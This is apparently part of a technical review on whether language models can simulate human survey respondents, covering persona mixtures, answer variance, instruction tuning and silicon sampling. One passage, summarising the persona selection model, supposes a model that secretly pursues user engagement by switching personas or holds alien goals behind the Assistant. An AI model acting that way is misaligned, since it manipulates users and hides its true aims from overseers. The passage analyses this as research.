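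The direct way to measure how much a person's answers vary is to repeat a problem in the same words. Zhen and Yu's tests presented each problem at least twice in each wording. If a person's answers differ between repeats 20 percent of the time and between the two wordings 25 percent of the time, the change in wording accounts for little of her inconsistency.

For a choice between two options, the split between wavering and disagreement has an exact form. Let p be one person's probability of gambling on a given problem, and let P be the average of p over the population. Then:

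P(1 − P) = variance of p between people + average of p(1 − p) within people

The left side is the total variation in a set of single answers. It depends only on the overall percentage, so one answer per person is enough to calculate the total, but not how much of it comes from differences between people and how much from variation within each person.

Wyszynski and Diederich collected many answers per person, which makes it possible to roughly separate differences between people from variation within one person. Their models describe each choice on an underlying scale where the random part of a single answer has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The standard deviation between people on this scale was about 2.4 among the online participants and about 1.0 among the students, so differences between people account for a little under two thirds of the variation in the online group and a little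 under a quarter in the student group. The remainder includes people's particular reactions to individual problems as well as true wavering, so it overstates how inconsistent each person was.

The contrast is still striking because the problems were nearly the same in both experiments. The students were more alike in age and education than the online participants, and they had one to three seconds to answer, while the online participants had five. The ratio of variation within one person to variation between people apparently isn't fixed, so researchers can't look up a standard human value to compare with a model's.

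The split also determines how much averaging helps. Suppose a woman's guesses of the number of beans in a jar run 100 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 60. The average squared error of one guess is 100² + 60², or 13,600. If she guesses twice and takes the mean, the scatter partly cancels but the habitual error stays, so the average squared error falls by 13 percent, to 100² + 60²/2, or 11,800. If she instead averages her guess with that of another person whose habitual error and scatter are just as large but unrelated to hers, both parts shrink and the expected squared error falls by half, to 6,800. Even the smaller gain requires her to make a new second guess rather than repeat the first from memory.

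Researchers often have data only on how people differ from one another, and want to use it in place of data on how one person varies. This works if everyone follows the same process and that process stays the same over time, a condition called ergodicity. When this condition doesn't hold, the two kinds of variation can differ in pattern as well as amount, and a factor associated with consistency across people may be unrelated to what makes one person more or less consistent.

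Among Wyszynski and Diederich's students, thinking may have been related to how consistent each person was from one condition to another, but not to differences between people. Each student answered some problems within three seconds and others within one. They were inconsistent in 62 percent of cases with the longer limit and 72 percent with the shorter one, so the same person seems to have been less consistent with less time to think. Yet students who described themselves as more analytical were no more consistent than the rest; the correlation between analytical style and inconsistency was 0.07. The one-second problems always came after the three-second ones in a session, so tiredness may have contributed to the higher inconsistency.

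## How one model can answer as many different people

A language model learns from text by many people who disagree with one another, but a single document usually has one author, whose views are mostly consistent within it. To predict the next sentence well, the model therefore has to consider who is probably writing.

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) illustrated this with an invented encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists ten things its one author believes. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 of these articles without author labels, then used it to generate new ones. Of these, 31 percent fitted the first kind of author, 33 percent fitted the second, and 36 percent fitted only an author who believes everything.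 The articles contradicted one another, but each could have come from one of the original authors.

### The mixture formula

The network's output was close to a *mixture*, a distribution made by first drawing a type of respondent and then drawing that type's answer. If z stands for the type, the probability of an answer is:

p(answer | prompt) = sum over types z of p(z | prompt) × p(answer | prompt, z)

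The first factor, p(z | prompt), is the weight of a type given the text so far. The second is the probability that this type would give the answer. In the encyclopedia, each type has a weight of one third before the first statement.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, apply a version of this formula to base models, with z covering a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. They argue that a base model's answers would approach those of real people if its training text were representative and it learned that text perfectly. The first condition is demanding because a type's weight depends on how much text its members have written, not on how many members it has, so people who post every day count for far more than people who never write.

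A persona prompt works by changing the weights. By Bayes' rule:

p(z | prompt) is proportional to p(z) × p(prompt | z)

A type gains weight when the prompt fits it. A prompt describing a 58-year-old Republican woman in rural Georgia raises the weight of everyone who matches that description and lowers everyone else's, but many different women still match. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs of the same persona prompt may therefore invent different jobs or different children, and that this is not an error. Each run has picked a different person from the group. To keep an invented detail, a researcher has to add it to the prompt. A long life story narrows the group much further than a list of attributes does. A silicon sample built from 1,000 short persona prompts is therefore closer to 1,000 groups, with one answer from each, than to 1,000 people.

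Earlier answers in the same conversation also change the weights. Suppose a model has two equally weighted types. The cautious type takes the sure option 90 percent of the time and the bold type 20 percent, so the chance of a sure first answer is 55 percent. After a sure answer, the cautious type's weight rises from 50 to 82 percent, and the chance of another sure answer to a similar question rises to 77 percent. After a gamble, the cautious type's weight drops to 11 percent and the chance of a sure answer to 28 percent. In a new conversation, the chance returns to 55 percent. Asking many questions in one conversation therefore tends to produce one fairly consistent respondent, while each new conversation draws a respondent again.

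Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same thing in the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot can play without picking one, as long as each answer fits its earlier answers. When the player gives up, it names some object that fits them all. If the player regenerates that last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid this by writing its choice down in hidden text, as today's reasoning models can do, but a new run would still start without the note.

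The weight a model gives to each persona can shift quickly. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), Llama-3.1-70B began to match a persona after only a few examples of that persona's answers, while smaller models often needed more. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures how improbable a model rates text written in character when its prompt does not mention the character. The model rates the opening words as very improbable, but over several dozen tokens its ratings move towards those of a model that was given the right role from the start. The paper suggests that weight is shifting from the usual assistant to the role, though it calls this interpretation speculative.

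### Two models that both answer 70/30

Variation in a model's answers can be split into a part within *personas*, the respondents it simulates, and a part between them, like the split for people in the previous section. This works if each persona is given its weight from the mixture formula.

If every persona in a model gives the first of two answers with probability p = 0.7, the variance within each persona is p(1 − p) = 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the variance between personas is zero. If instead seven personas in ten always give the first answer and the other three never do, the variance within each persona is zero, and the variance between personas is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², which is also 0.21. Many models lie between these extremes.

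| Invented model | Within personas | Between personas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every persona answers 70/30 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Half answer 90/10, half answer 50/50 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Seven in ten always give the first answer, three never do | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A hundred fresh runs would look the same from all three models, even though the model in the top row resembles one undecided person and the model in the bottom row resembles a divided electorate. More runs would only give a better estimate of the 70 percent. To tell the models apart, a researcher needs several answers from the same persona, and therefore some way to hold the persona fixed.

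Nakajima (2026), in *Passing Coarse Marginal Checks Can Be Cheap*, tried to measure the split in a small study of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. He wrote sixteen persona prompts and had each persona play six repeated prisoner's dilemmas under each condition. In these games, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate. At face value, differences between personas accounted for 85 to 96 percent of the variation in opening moves.

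However, a persona that cooperated in all six games might not cooperate in a seventh. When Nakajima allowed for this, the estimates fell to between 63 and 71 percent, or to between 47 and 53 percent under a different starting assumption about how consistently personas usually choose. His choice of personas also built in large differences, because he gave half of them mostly cooperative traits, such as being agreeable and patient, and the other half mostly the opposite. And since each prompt still fits many possible people, some of the variation he counts as within a persona could be variation between types of people.

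### When the wording changes who answers

The earlier calculation that at least half of the 1981 population would reverse their choices relies on random assignment, which keeps the mix of people the same across wordings. Each respondent's character is formed before she reads the problem, and reading about deaths instead of lives saved does not change it.

A model's prompt includes the wording of the problem, so the wording can affect the weights p(z | prompt). Suppose that, however the problem is worded, a model's cautious type always takes the sure option and its bold type always gambles. If the cautious type has a weight of 72 percent under gain wording and 22 percent under loss wording, and the bold type makes up the rest, the model reproduces the 1981 percentages exactly. Its framing gap is 50 points even though neither type changes its choice, so for a model, the smallest share of reversers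 that could produce these figures is zero.

In general, a model's framing gap has two parts:

framing gap = sum over z of p(z | gain) × [p(sure | gain, z) − p(sure | loss, z)]
 + sum over z of [p(z | gain) − p(z | loss)] × p(sure | loss, z)

The first line measures how much the types themselves respond to the wording, and the second measures how much the mix of types changes. In a human experiment, random assignment keeps the second line near zero. In the example, the first line is zero and the second is 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50.

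To shift the mix that far, the odds of cautious to bold would have to fall from 72:28 to 22:78, a factor of about nine. The "saved" wording would therefore have to be about nine times better evidence of a cautious writer than the "die" wording, which seems unlikely when only a few words change. A factor of two is more plausible, and would still produce a gap of about 17 points in a model whose two types were otherwise evenly balanced. Such selection could therefore explain a modest framing gap, or part of a large one.

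There is good evidence that changing one detail of a prompt can change what a model assumes about the rest of the situation. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, to answer as a grocery store customer. They tested 40 products at eleven prices each, from zero to twice the regular price. In one set of prompts, the model had to fill in what the customer had last paid for the product, and it gave higher past prices when the current price was higher. It also gave higher prices for a competing product and more days before the product expired. These may well rise together in real shops, but an experimenter who changes only the product's current price leaves the others unchanged.

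Gui and Toubia then asked the model whether the customer would buy the product, running the prompt 50 times for each product and price. They also asked about 1,000 Americans, who bought less as the price rose. The model's purchases first increased with the price and then fell, even excluding the price of zero. This makes some sense if a very low price suggests that a carton is about to go off. However, the guesses about expiry dates and the decisions to buy came from separate prompts, so the experiment does not show that one caused the other.

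Specifying more details did not fully solve the problem. Adding demographic attributes brought the model closer to the human curve, but when Gui and Toubia also specified the price of Coca-Cola's competitor, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than its rival. Real shoppers are less attentive to price differences. Mentioning the competitor's price held it constant but also made it the main consideration. The same effect would be a problem in a framing study that tried to hold a respondent's character constant.

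Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model that the experimenter set the price at random. This reduced GPT-4o-mini's average error in the probability of buying from 0.53 to 0.40, and helped at least somewhat in every model they tried, up to GPT-4.1. But the new prompt also asked the model to predict customers' choices as an expert instead of answering as a customer, which may account for some of the improvement.

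In the price experiment, the customer's situation was mostly what changed. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, apply the same reasoning to changes in who the simulated person is. They imagine a trial of two health coaches in which the model plays a 30-year-old man. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model may respond as a serious athlete would. The other speaks more generally, so the model may respond as someone less active. If the second man is happier with his coach, it could be because he is easier to please. In a real trial, the average responses to both coaches come from the same population, but in the simulated trial each comes from whatever population the model associates with that coach.

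Lin and colleagues checked for this by asking simulated users about things a treatment could not alter, such as their race, and comparing the answers across treatments. The answers shifted in several families of models. Persona prompts can have similar side effects. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), changing only a simulated user's attitude to risk could also change the colour of phone case the user chose.

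In Nakajima's study, rewording and moving one sentence of the instructions raised GPT-4.1's cooperation from 0 of 40 choices to 37 of 40 when the model had no persona prompt. With persona prompts, cooperation under the two versions differed by only 7 or 8 percentage points, averaged over his sixteen personas. This is what one would expect if the sentence had determined which type of person the model answered as, and the persona prompts then determined it instead. But an instruction to be competitive might outweigh a change of wording whether or not the model contains such types.

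### What the types might be

For Andreas, the types are authors, each with beliefs, desires and intentions. He argues that when a model is trained on text by people who contradict one another, we should expect only the author it is currently simulating to have beliefs, not the model as a whole. This author can be determined by chance as the model generates text, rather than in advance. If the model has written "the best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample the word "sentient", the rest of the text has to suit an author who believes in sentient rutabagas.

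Shanahan and colleagues instead describe the model as playing characters. Its training text includes novels and screenplays as well as biographies and interviews, so it can play a jilted lover or a rogue computer as readily as a voter from Ohio. They compare it to an improvising performer who works out the part as the scene goes on. Like Andreas, they do not think the underlying model has beliefs or goals of its own. On their account, a "simulated population" could include fictional characters, in which case it would not be a sample of any public. If characters in novels gamble more than readers do, the model's answers may also favor gambling.

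Both accounts fit base models best. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends the idea to assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. On their account, a base model can simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one, which they call the Assistant. Each training example counts as evidence about what sort of character would reply that way. This would explain why a model trained to use archaic names for birds went on to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. It would also explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5, when asked why humans crave sugar, writes about "our ancestors" and "our bodies".

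According to the formal statement of *the persona selection model*, training leaves a distribution over versions of the Assistant, and the text of each conversation narrows it further. If the Assistant were one character, its biases might be like those of one person, but it need not be one coherent persona across all contexts. The wording of a problem could therefore still affect which version replies.

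Kang and colleagues disagree, at least about personality. They hold that after instruction tuning, which also reduces the variety of a model's answers, the personality in z hardly depends on the prompt, and that only things like the speaker's goals still depend on it. If so, a tuned model's framing gap would mostly be its one persona's response to the wording. Gui and Toubia's results do not settle this. The assumptions of GPT-4o-mini, a tuned model, clearly depended on the prompt, but the clearest changes were in prices and expiry dates, not in the customer's character.

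Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains. At one extreme, the model is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs, and any goals belong to the Assistant. At the other, the model has alien goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. They also describe a case in between, in which training produces a simple mechanism for switching personas. For example, a model trained to keep users engaged might change persona whenever the user seemed bored. The model as a whole would then consistently pursue engagement, even if none of its personas cared about it.

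Marks and colleagues also discuss behaviour that doesn't seem to fit any character. When someone asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it concluded in its reasoning that this was correct, but began its reply by calling it incorrect, then corrected itself. The researchers suggest that the model was trying to play the Assistant but had contradictory ideas about how the Assistant answers such questions. They may be right, but their account is hard to test because almost any strange behaviour could be explained as a character played badly.

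### Whether the mixture describes the mechanism

The mixture formula can fit any model. A 70/30 split between two answers can be written as one type whose answer varies, as two types that each always give one answer, or in endless other ways. So even if a model's answers to one question look like a mixture, that is no evidence that anything inside the model corresponds to the types. Shanahan and colleagues say they take no position on whether characters are represented inside the model. Researchers can test the idea by requiring the same types to account for answers to several questions, or by looking for the types in the model's internal state.

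Andreas could identify the kind of author with 98 percent accuracy from his small network's state halfway through an article. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, it produced that kind of author's statements 89 percent of the time. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) examined Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, and found that its internal state while processing a question could be used to predict, better than chance, whether its answer would be true. The paper takes this as a sign that the model was already inferring whether a truthful kind of speaker should reply.

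In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small models on sequences from simple random processes, such as rolls of differently loaded dice. When a sequence came from a familiar die, the model's internal state was roughly a weighted average of the patterns it had learned for each die, as in the mixture formula, with weights close to those given by Bayes' rule. When the die was new, the model relied on a largely separate part of its internal state and estimated the odds from the rolls themselves. If large language models behave similarly, a mixture of known authors might describe them well on familiar kinds of text and poorly on unfamiliar ones. Yan and colleagues also report that, in one instruction-tuned language model, internal weights on personas changed as evidence accumulated, much as Bayes' rule requires.

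Other results count against a strictly Bayesian mechanism. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) introduced the view that models infer a hidden source from the text so far and update on it. The cautious and bold types from earlier illustrate a testable consequence of this view. The chance of a sure answer started at 55 percent, then moved to 77 percent after a sure answer and 28 percent after a gamble. Weighted by the probability of each first answer, the two updated chances average 55 percent. A Bayesian who treats the order of the data as irrelevant must always show this balance, known as the martingale property, because she cannot expect in advance to change her mind in a particular direction.

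In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested language models for the property, found violations, and concluded that the models' learning from context is not Bayesian. A single answer can still be written as a mixture. But earlier answers and persona prompts may not shift the weights by the amounts the formula predicts, so a researcher cannot calculate from the prompt alone which respondents she will get.

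Some effects of wording are also hard to describe as a change of respondent. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027), a review by the psychologist Zhicheng Lin, cites an experiment by Oh and Demberg on moral dilemmas. Relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences about whom to save. The models were more likely reacting to the labels themselves than answering as a different person. A theory would predict nothing if it added a new type of author for every such result, such as one who appears whenever the options have brackets and who values lives differently from everyone else.

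## What instruction tuning does to the range of answers

A model that contains a mixture of respondents should be able to give mixed answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) tested this in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* by asking GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, to answer A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent. It answered A in all 200 runs at temperature 1. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction changed which answer the model gave but did not make it mix the two.

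Raising the temperature to 2, the maximum OpenAI allows, would not have produced a 70/30 split. At temperature 1, that split requires the model's score for A to exceed its score for B by about 0.85. The actual difference was 14.75, which makes A roughly 2.5 million times as likely as B. At temperature 2, B would still appear only about once in 1,600 runs, and reaching 70/30 would take a temperature of about 17. Without the instruction the difference was 6.5, so asking for a mixture made the model more one-sided.

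### Before and after tuning

An *answer distribution* is the share of answers that fall on each option of one question. *Total variation distance* measures how far apart two such distributions, P and Q, are:

TV(P, Q) = ½ × sum over options x of |P(x) − Q(x)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the smallest share of answers that would have to change to turn one into the other. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no option in common. GPT-4o's 100/0 split between A and B is 0.30 away from the requested 70/30, because 30 of every 100 answers would have to change from A to B.

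Jang and colleagues used this measure to compare three tuned models with their base models. They asked the models for five distributions: a fair coin, a 70/30 split, an even distribution over five numbers, and two uneven ones over five numbers. Each model gave 200 answers for each distribution.

| Model | Average distance, base | Average distance, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
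| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The tuned Qwen averaged 0.54 on these requests, the same score a model would get by always giving the most likely answer. The other two tuned models kept some variety, and the tuned Llama came within 0.02 of the 70/30 split, closer than its base model did. All three base models were also unreliable, missing both of the uneven five-number distributions by at least 0.30.

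For another model, OLMo-2, the developers have released a copy from each stage of training, and the distance grew at every stage. It was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after training on ranked answers, and 0.442 after training with rewards for answers that a program can check. More training does not by itself increase the distance. A coding version of Qwen's base model, trained on trillions more tokens without instruction tuning, scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203.

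The base models in the table saw three worked examples before each question and the tuned models saw none, so the difference in prompts could explain part of the gap. Jang and colleagues therefore kept the prompt the same and applied tuning's changes to the model's parameters in steps. Qwen's distance rose from 0.198 with none of the changes to 0.459 with all of them. This increase is about three quarters of the original gap, so most of the gap comes from the tuning itself.

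Jang and colleagues also tested five models newer than GPT-4o. When asked for a 70/30 split between two answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the likelier answer in every run, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 in 99 percent of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 83 percent and GPT-5.4 in 77 percent. GPT-5.4 was also the most varied when asked for a random number from 1 to 100, giving 59 different numbers in 200 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 47 every time. The problem is therefore widespread, but its severity varies too much for one model's figure to be applied to another.

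### Where the narrowing comes from

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that tuning mostly exposes preferences the base model already had. They tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on about a thousand examples, including 30 metaphors on topics they did not plan to test. The tuned model had a favourite metaphor for four of the five test topics, although none of those favourites appeared in the examples. After they added one example calling time a sandwich, 48 of the model's next 100 metaphors for time still called it a river. The model learned an implausible metaphor only when the training examples contained five to seven copies of it.

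*The Alignment Tax* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from tests of Qwen3-14B. Ten answers to the same question fell into an average of 9.3 groups of similar answers before tuning and 3.6 after. But the paper grouped answers by the word pairs they shared, so two rewordings of one claim could count as different answers. That would inflate the base model's figure. The two findings are also compatible, because a base model might prefer rivers and still give answers in the form of essays, jokes and forum posts until tuning removes that variety.

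The training examples matter as well. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much answers to the same prompt differed in meaning across several versions of Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo-2. A version trained to reason in writing, using the outputs of only two other models, lost 62 percent of the base model's variety in its first stage of tuning. A version that answers directly, trained on a wider range of sources, was 38 percent below the base model after that stage and lost another 23 percent when trained on ranked answers. In the end, the two versions kept 38 and 34 percent of the original variety, respectively. Versions that skipped both stages and were trained only with rewards kept 93 percent.

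Some of the variety lost in mathematics and coding consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. That is less true of prompts about contested values, where the reasoning version lost 78 percent of its variety. Switching off its written reasoning did not restore the variety.

Safety training does not always narrow a model's range of answers. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), removing it raised the variance of gpt-oss's survey answers from 0.85 to 0.90 of the human level but lowered Gemma 3's from 0.67 to 0.45. Further training can reduce the narrowing. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), three of four models repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as survey data would predict, and fine-tuning on answers from the target population brought all four closer to that data.

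### Answering a survey and describing it

Jang and colleagues then compared GPT-4o's answers with real people's opinions. They took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and put each one to GPT-4o under 100 persona prompts. Each prompt gave a person's race, sex, age, education, income and party. The pooled answers differed from Pew's results by 0.46 on average.

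Another test ran 100 pairs of a persona and a question 50 times each. In 57 percent of the pairs, all 50 answers were the same, and in 80 percent, more than 45 were. A short persona prompt fits many people, so answers this uniform leave out the disagreement among them.

Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question did not help. The distance was 0.48, not significantly different from 0.46. Dropping the personas and asking the model, in a single call, what share of the public would choose each option cut the distance to 0.22. Three smaller open models showed the same pattern, with distances of 0.44 to 0.53 for pooled answers and 0.24 to 0.29 for estimated shares. Jang and colleagues did not repeat the survey test on the five later models, although all five could accurately lay out a distribution specified in the prompt.

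So a model can contain a lot of information about a population and still answer each prompt more like one respondent. That information is not evidence of a simulated population. A woman who follows politics may know that the country is split 60/40 on a tax and still give her own view every time a pollster calls. Pew also publishes its results, so GPT-4o may have memorized some of them. Jang and colleagues warn that descriptions may be worse for populations that the training text covers poorly.

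The model's lists of imaginary answers also look more like a summary of poll results than answers from separate respondents. When Jang and colleagues asked for 20 coin flips in one reply, GPT-4o tended to alternate heads and tails, and the order was the same in all ten lists. When asked for a list of only one item, it returned to its usual single answer. The model seems to get the proportions right by arranging the whole list, which it can't do when each answer comes from a separate conversation.

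### Variety among simulated people

Answers can also vary without representing distinct people. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested for this using an earlier experiment in which people twice chose the colour they associated with each of 199 words. Each person's two choices were closer together than choices by two different people. If everyone drew from the same pool of associations, the two differences would be about equal. Murthy and colleagues' score for the gap between them, which is zero when they are equal, averaged 15.8 for people.

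One study simulated 150 people in each of several models with about 7 billion parameters, using either persona prompts or higher temperatures. No model came near the human score. Models that had also learned from ranked answers usually scored the same as or lower than counterparts without that training. Most of those counterparts had already learned to follow instructions, so this comparison covers only the later part of tuning. The human score may also be a little high, since people could remember their first colour when they made their second choice.

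In a second test, the models judged which of two animals or politicians was more like a third. Two randomly chosen people agreed on these judgements about half the time, and two simulated people agreed about as often or less. But when Murthy and colleagues looked for groups who understood each concept in the same way, they usually found only one group among the simulated people, while real people often fell into several, especially on politicians. The simulated people therefore disagreed as people with identical views would if they were unsure of their answers.

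Putting an unrelated or scrambled sentence from Wikipedia before the question added more variety to the answers than persona prompts did. A researcher who counted only the number of different answers could mistake this noise for a more diverse population.

Tuning can also change whose view the model gives. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) compared six base models with their tuned versions. The prompts described a person and that person's attitude to a group, such as a Democrat who dislikes Republicans, and asked for the person's opinion of the group. Base models gave an opinion that fitted the stated attitude nearly 80 percent of the time. Tuned models did so about 20 percentage points less often, even when instructed not to editorialise or reply as an AI assistant, and almost a quarter of their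 replies still contained remarks from an assistant's point of view.

A third of the prompts stated a dislike. About a third of the base models' replies were negative about the group, compared with 9 percent of the tuned models' replies. When a prompt stated a dislike, the tuned models' replies seem to have come less from the persona than from the Assistant, the character that Marks and colleagues think tuning selects.

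Lyman and colleagues also asked the models to imitate 1,322 Americans who had each listed four words for Democrats and four for Republicans. Tuned models matched the human answers more closely than base models did in how often they mentioned social groups, but less closely in how extreme their words were. The base models were too negative, while the tuned models were too positive. People and base models both described Republicans more harshly than Democrats, and tuning greatly reduced this difference. Tuned models also followed the task's format better. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither kind of model is the better simulator in every respect.

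### From one repeated answer to one individual

When a tuned model gives the same answer 200 times, the answer may be only a default, even though the consistency resembles a person's firm opinion. For example, when Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78 percent of runs. When they told it not to pick 42, it gave 37 in 52 percent.

The order of the options can also decide the answer. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), Park, Schoenegger and Zhu ran 14 psychology studies on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, about 1,000 times each. In six of the studies, at least one central question got the same answer in at least 99 percent of runs. On a question about its politics, GPT-3.5 chose strongly conservative in 99.6 percent of runs when that option came last, and strongly liberal in 99.3 percent when the scale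 was reversed to put that option last.

The model's answers were a little more consistent in the rest of the political survey. After the model had called itself liberal, its answers about what matters morally moved towards those of human liberals, but they were still closer to those of human conservatives. This partial shift resembles the way earlier answers in a conversation can change the weights in a mixture.

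Six of the nine uniform answers that Park and colleagues tested stayed the same when the order changed. One was that it is wrong to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others. GPT-3.5 gave this answer in over 99 percent of runs in both orders, so it looks more like a settled view than the model's politics, which changed with the order. But GPT-3.5 also gave it in all 982 runs in which it answered as people of randomly chosen age, race, religion and education. Those answers should have varied, since 17 percent of some 6,800 real respondents thought the act permissible.

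Later models are less rigid about personas, but the wording of a question and the order of its options still affect their answers. In Jang and colleagues' survey test, GPT-4o's Democratic and Republican personas gave significantly different answers to 27 of 50 questions. When the researchers varied the option order and question phrasing from call to call, the same persona gave much more varied answers, and the distance from Pew's results fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Varying only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect. The differences between parties also came closer to the real ones, so the added variety was not just noise. Jang and colleagues leave open why a new order changes an answer that is otherwise fixed. Repeated runs therefore give a constant answer only to one exact prompt, which is much less than a person's opinion.

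A repeated answer could also be the majority view of a simulated population. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a 70/30 split between two answers, and then for 30/70, it gave whichever answer was meant to be more common. If a model treated opinion questions this way, it would be as consistent as a person with firm opinions, but its full set of answers might not match any one person's, like the group profiles that Regenwetter and colleagues warn against.

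Uniform answers also make biases hard to measure. A problem in Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 article asks whether people would drive to a distant shop to save money on one of two items. The saving is the same in both versions, but people are more willing to go when it applies to the cheaper item. In the original study, 68 percent would go in that version and 29 percent in the other. In a large replication, the figures were 49 and 32 percent. GPT-3.5 chose to go in every run of both versions. Either the wording had no influence on the model, or the model, like the most cautious people in Wyszynski and Diederich's study, favored one option too strongly for an influence to show.

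## How simulated samples compare with real respondents

Argyle and colleagues introduced silicon samples in 2023, in *Out of One, Many*. They took the backgrounds of real participants in the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of US voters, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer as each of them. They were testing for *algorithmic fidelity*, their term for a suitably prompted model's ability to reproduce the links among ideas, attitudes and circumstances found in the human group it imitates. According to Wang (2026), in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, they reported correlations similar to the human ones on a set of political questions. But they compared groups, and *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* quotes them as saying they did not evaluate individuals.

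Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) reran classic social science experiments with simulated participants and judged the results in aggregate. Bisbee and colleagues (2024) found that simulated answers varied less than human answers and changed with the wording of the prompt. Statistical relationships estimated from the simulated answers also differed from those estimated from human answers.

A simulated sample can match the averages of real respondents but not the spread of their answers. It can also match both and still consist of simulated respondents unlike anyone in the real population. Even a realistic simulated population may not contain a good copy of any particular person.

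### Averages

Simulated samples have done best on averages. In research that Schröder and colleagues review, GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 simulate 70 survey experiments, and the effects it predicted correlated at 0.91 with the real ones. These effects, like the framing gap, are differences between groups that received different treatments, so a model might predict the framing gap well for a whole population without being right about any particular person.

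High correlations can also be misleading. Wang compared two small models released in 2024, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, with the European Social Survey, using 42 questions in 30 countries. With all questions and countries pooled, Qwen's averages correlated at 0.82 with the real ones. But the questions have scales of different lengths, so any model would achieve part of that correlation just by staying within each scale. When the correlation across countries was calculated separately for each question, the median was 0.44.

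Most of the model's success came from the country's name. When the prompt gave only a person's gender, age and birth year, the median correlation was −0.03, and adding the country raised it to 0.52. Adding details such as education, income and politics brought no consistent improvement. Averaging neighbouring countries' real results ranked the countries about as well as the model did and came much closer to their actual levels. Wang concludes that the model applies one assumption to each country. If so, its national averages do not come from simulating many people with different views.

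Schröder and colleagues tested whether the match on moral questions would hold when small changes in wording altered the meaning. They rewrote 30 of the scenarios. In one, a person cuts off a local elder's beard "to shame him", and the rewrite changed this to "to shave him". On a scale where negative numbers mean immoral, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. The model also strongly approved both of someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves and of someone who pays them off before buying food for their children, whereas people approved only of the first.

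This is the reverse of a framing effect, because the outcomes change while the wording stays almost the same. The people responded to the new meaning, while the model apparently responded to how similar the sentences were. A model's close match with people on well-known scenarios is therefore weak evidence that it will match them on new ones.

Pew Research Center ran a larger and more recent test for *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers? Not Really* (September 2026). It built *digital twins*, simulated people who are each based on one real person, from members of its survey panel and ran them on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each twin's profile included the person's demographics, religious attendance, ideology, past votes and 71 items from an earlier survey on political values. A second model added notes on what the profile implied. The twins then took three surveys from the first half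 of 2026, one question at a time, with their earlier answers kept in the prompt.

Even with so much information, some of the averages were far off. Ninety-eight percent of the twins said China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, compared with 42 percent of real Americans. Pew Research Center also reports that 88 percent of the twins thought India's influence was growing, compared with 30 percent of Americans, and that 92 percent thought Iran's had stayed the same, compared with 33 percent of Americans. Pew picked these examples to show where the twins went wrong, so they do not represent the typical error.

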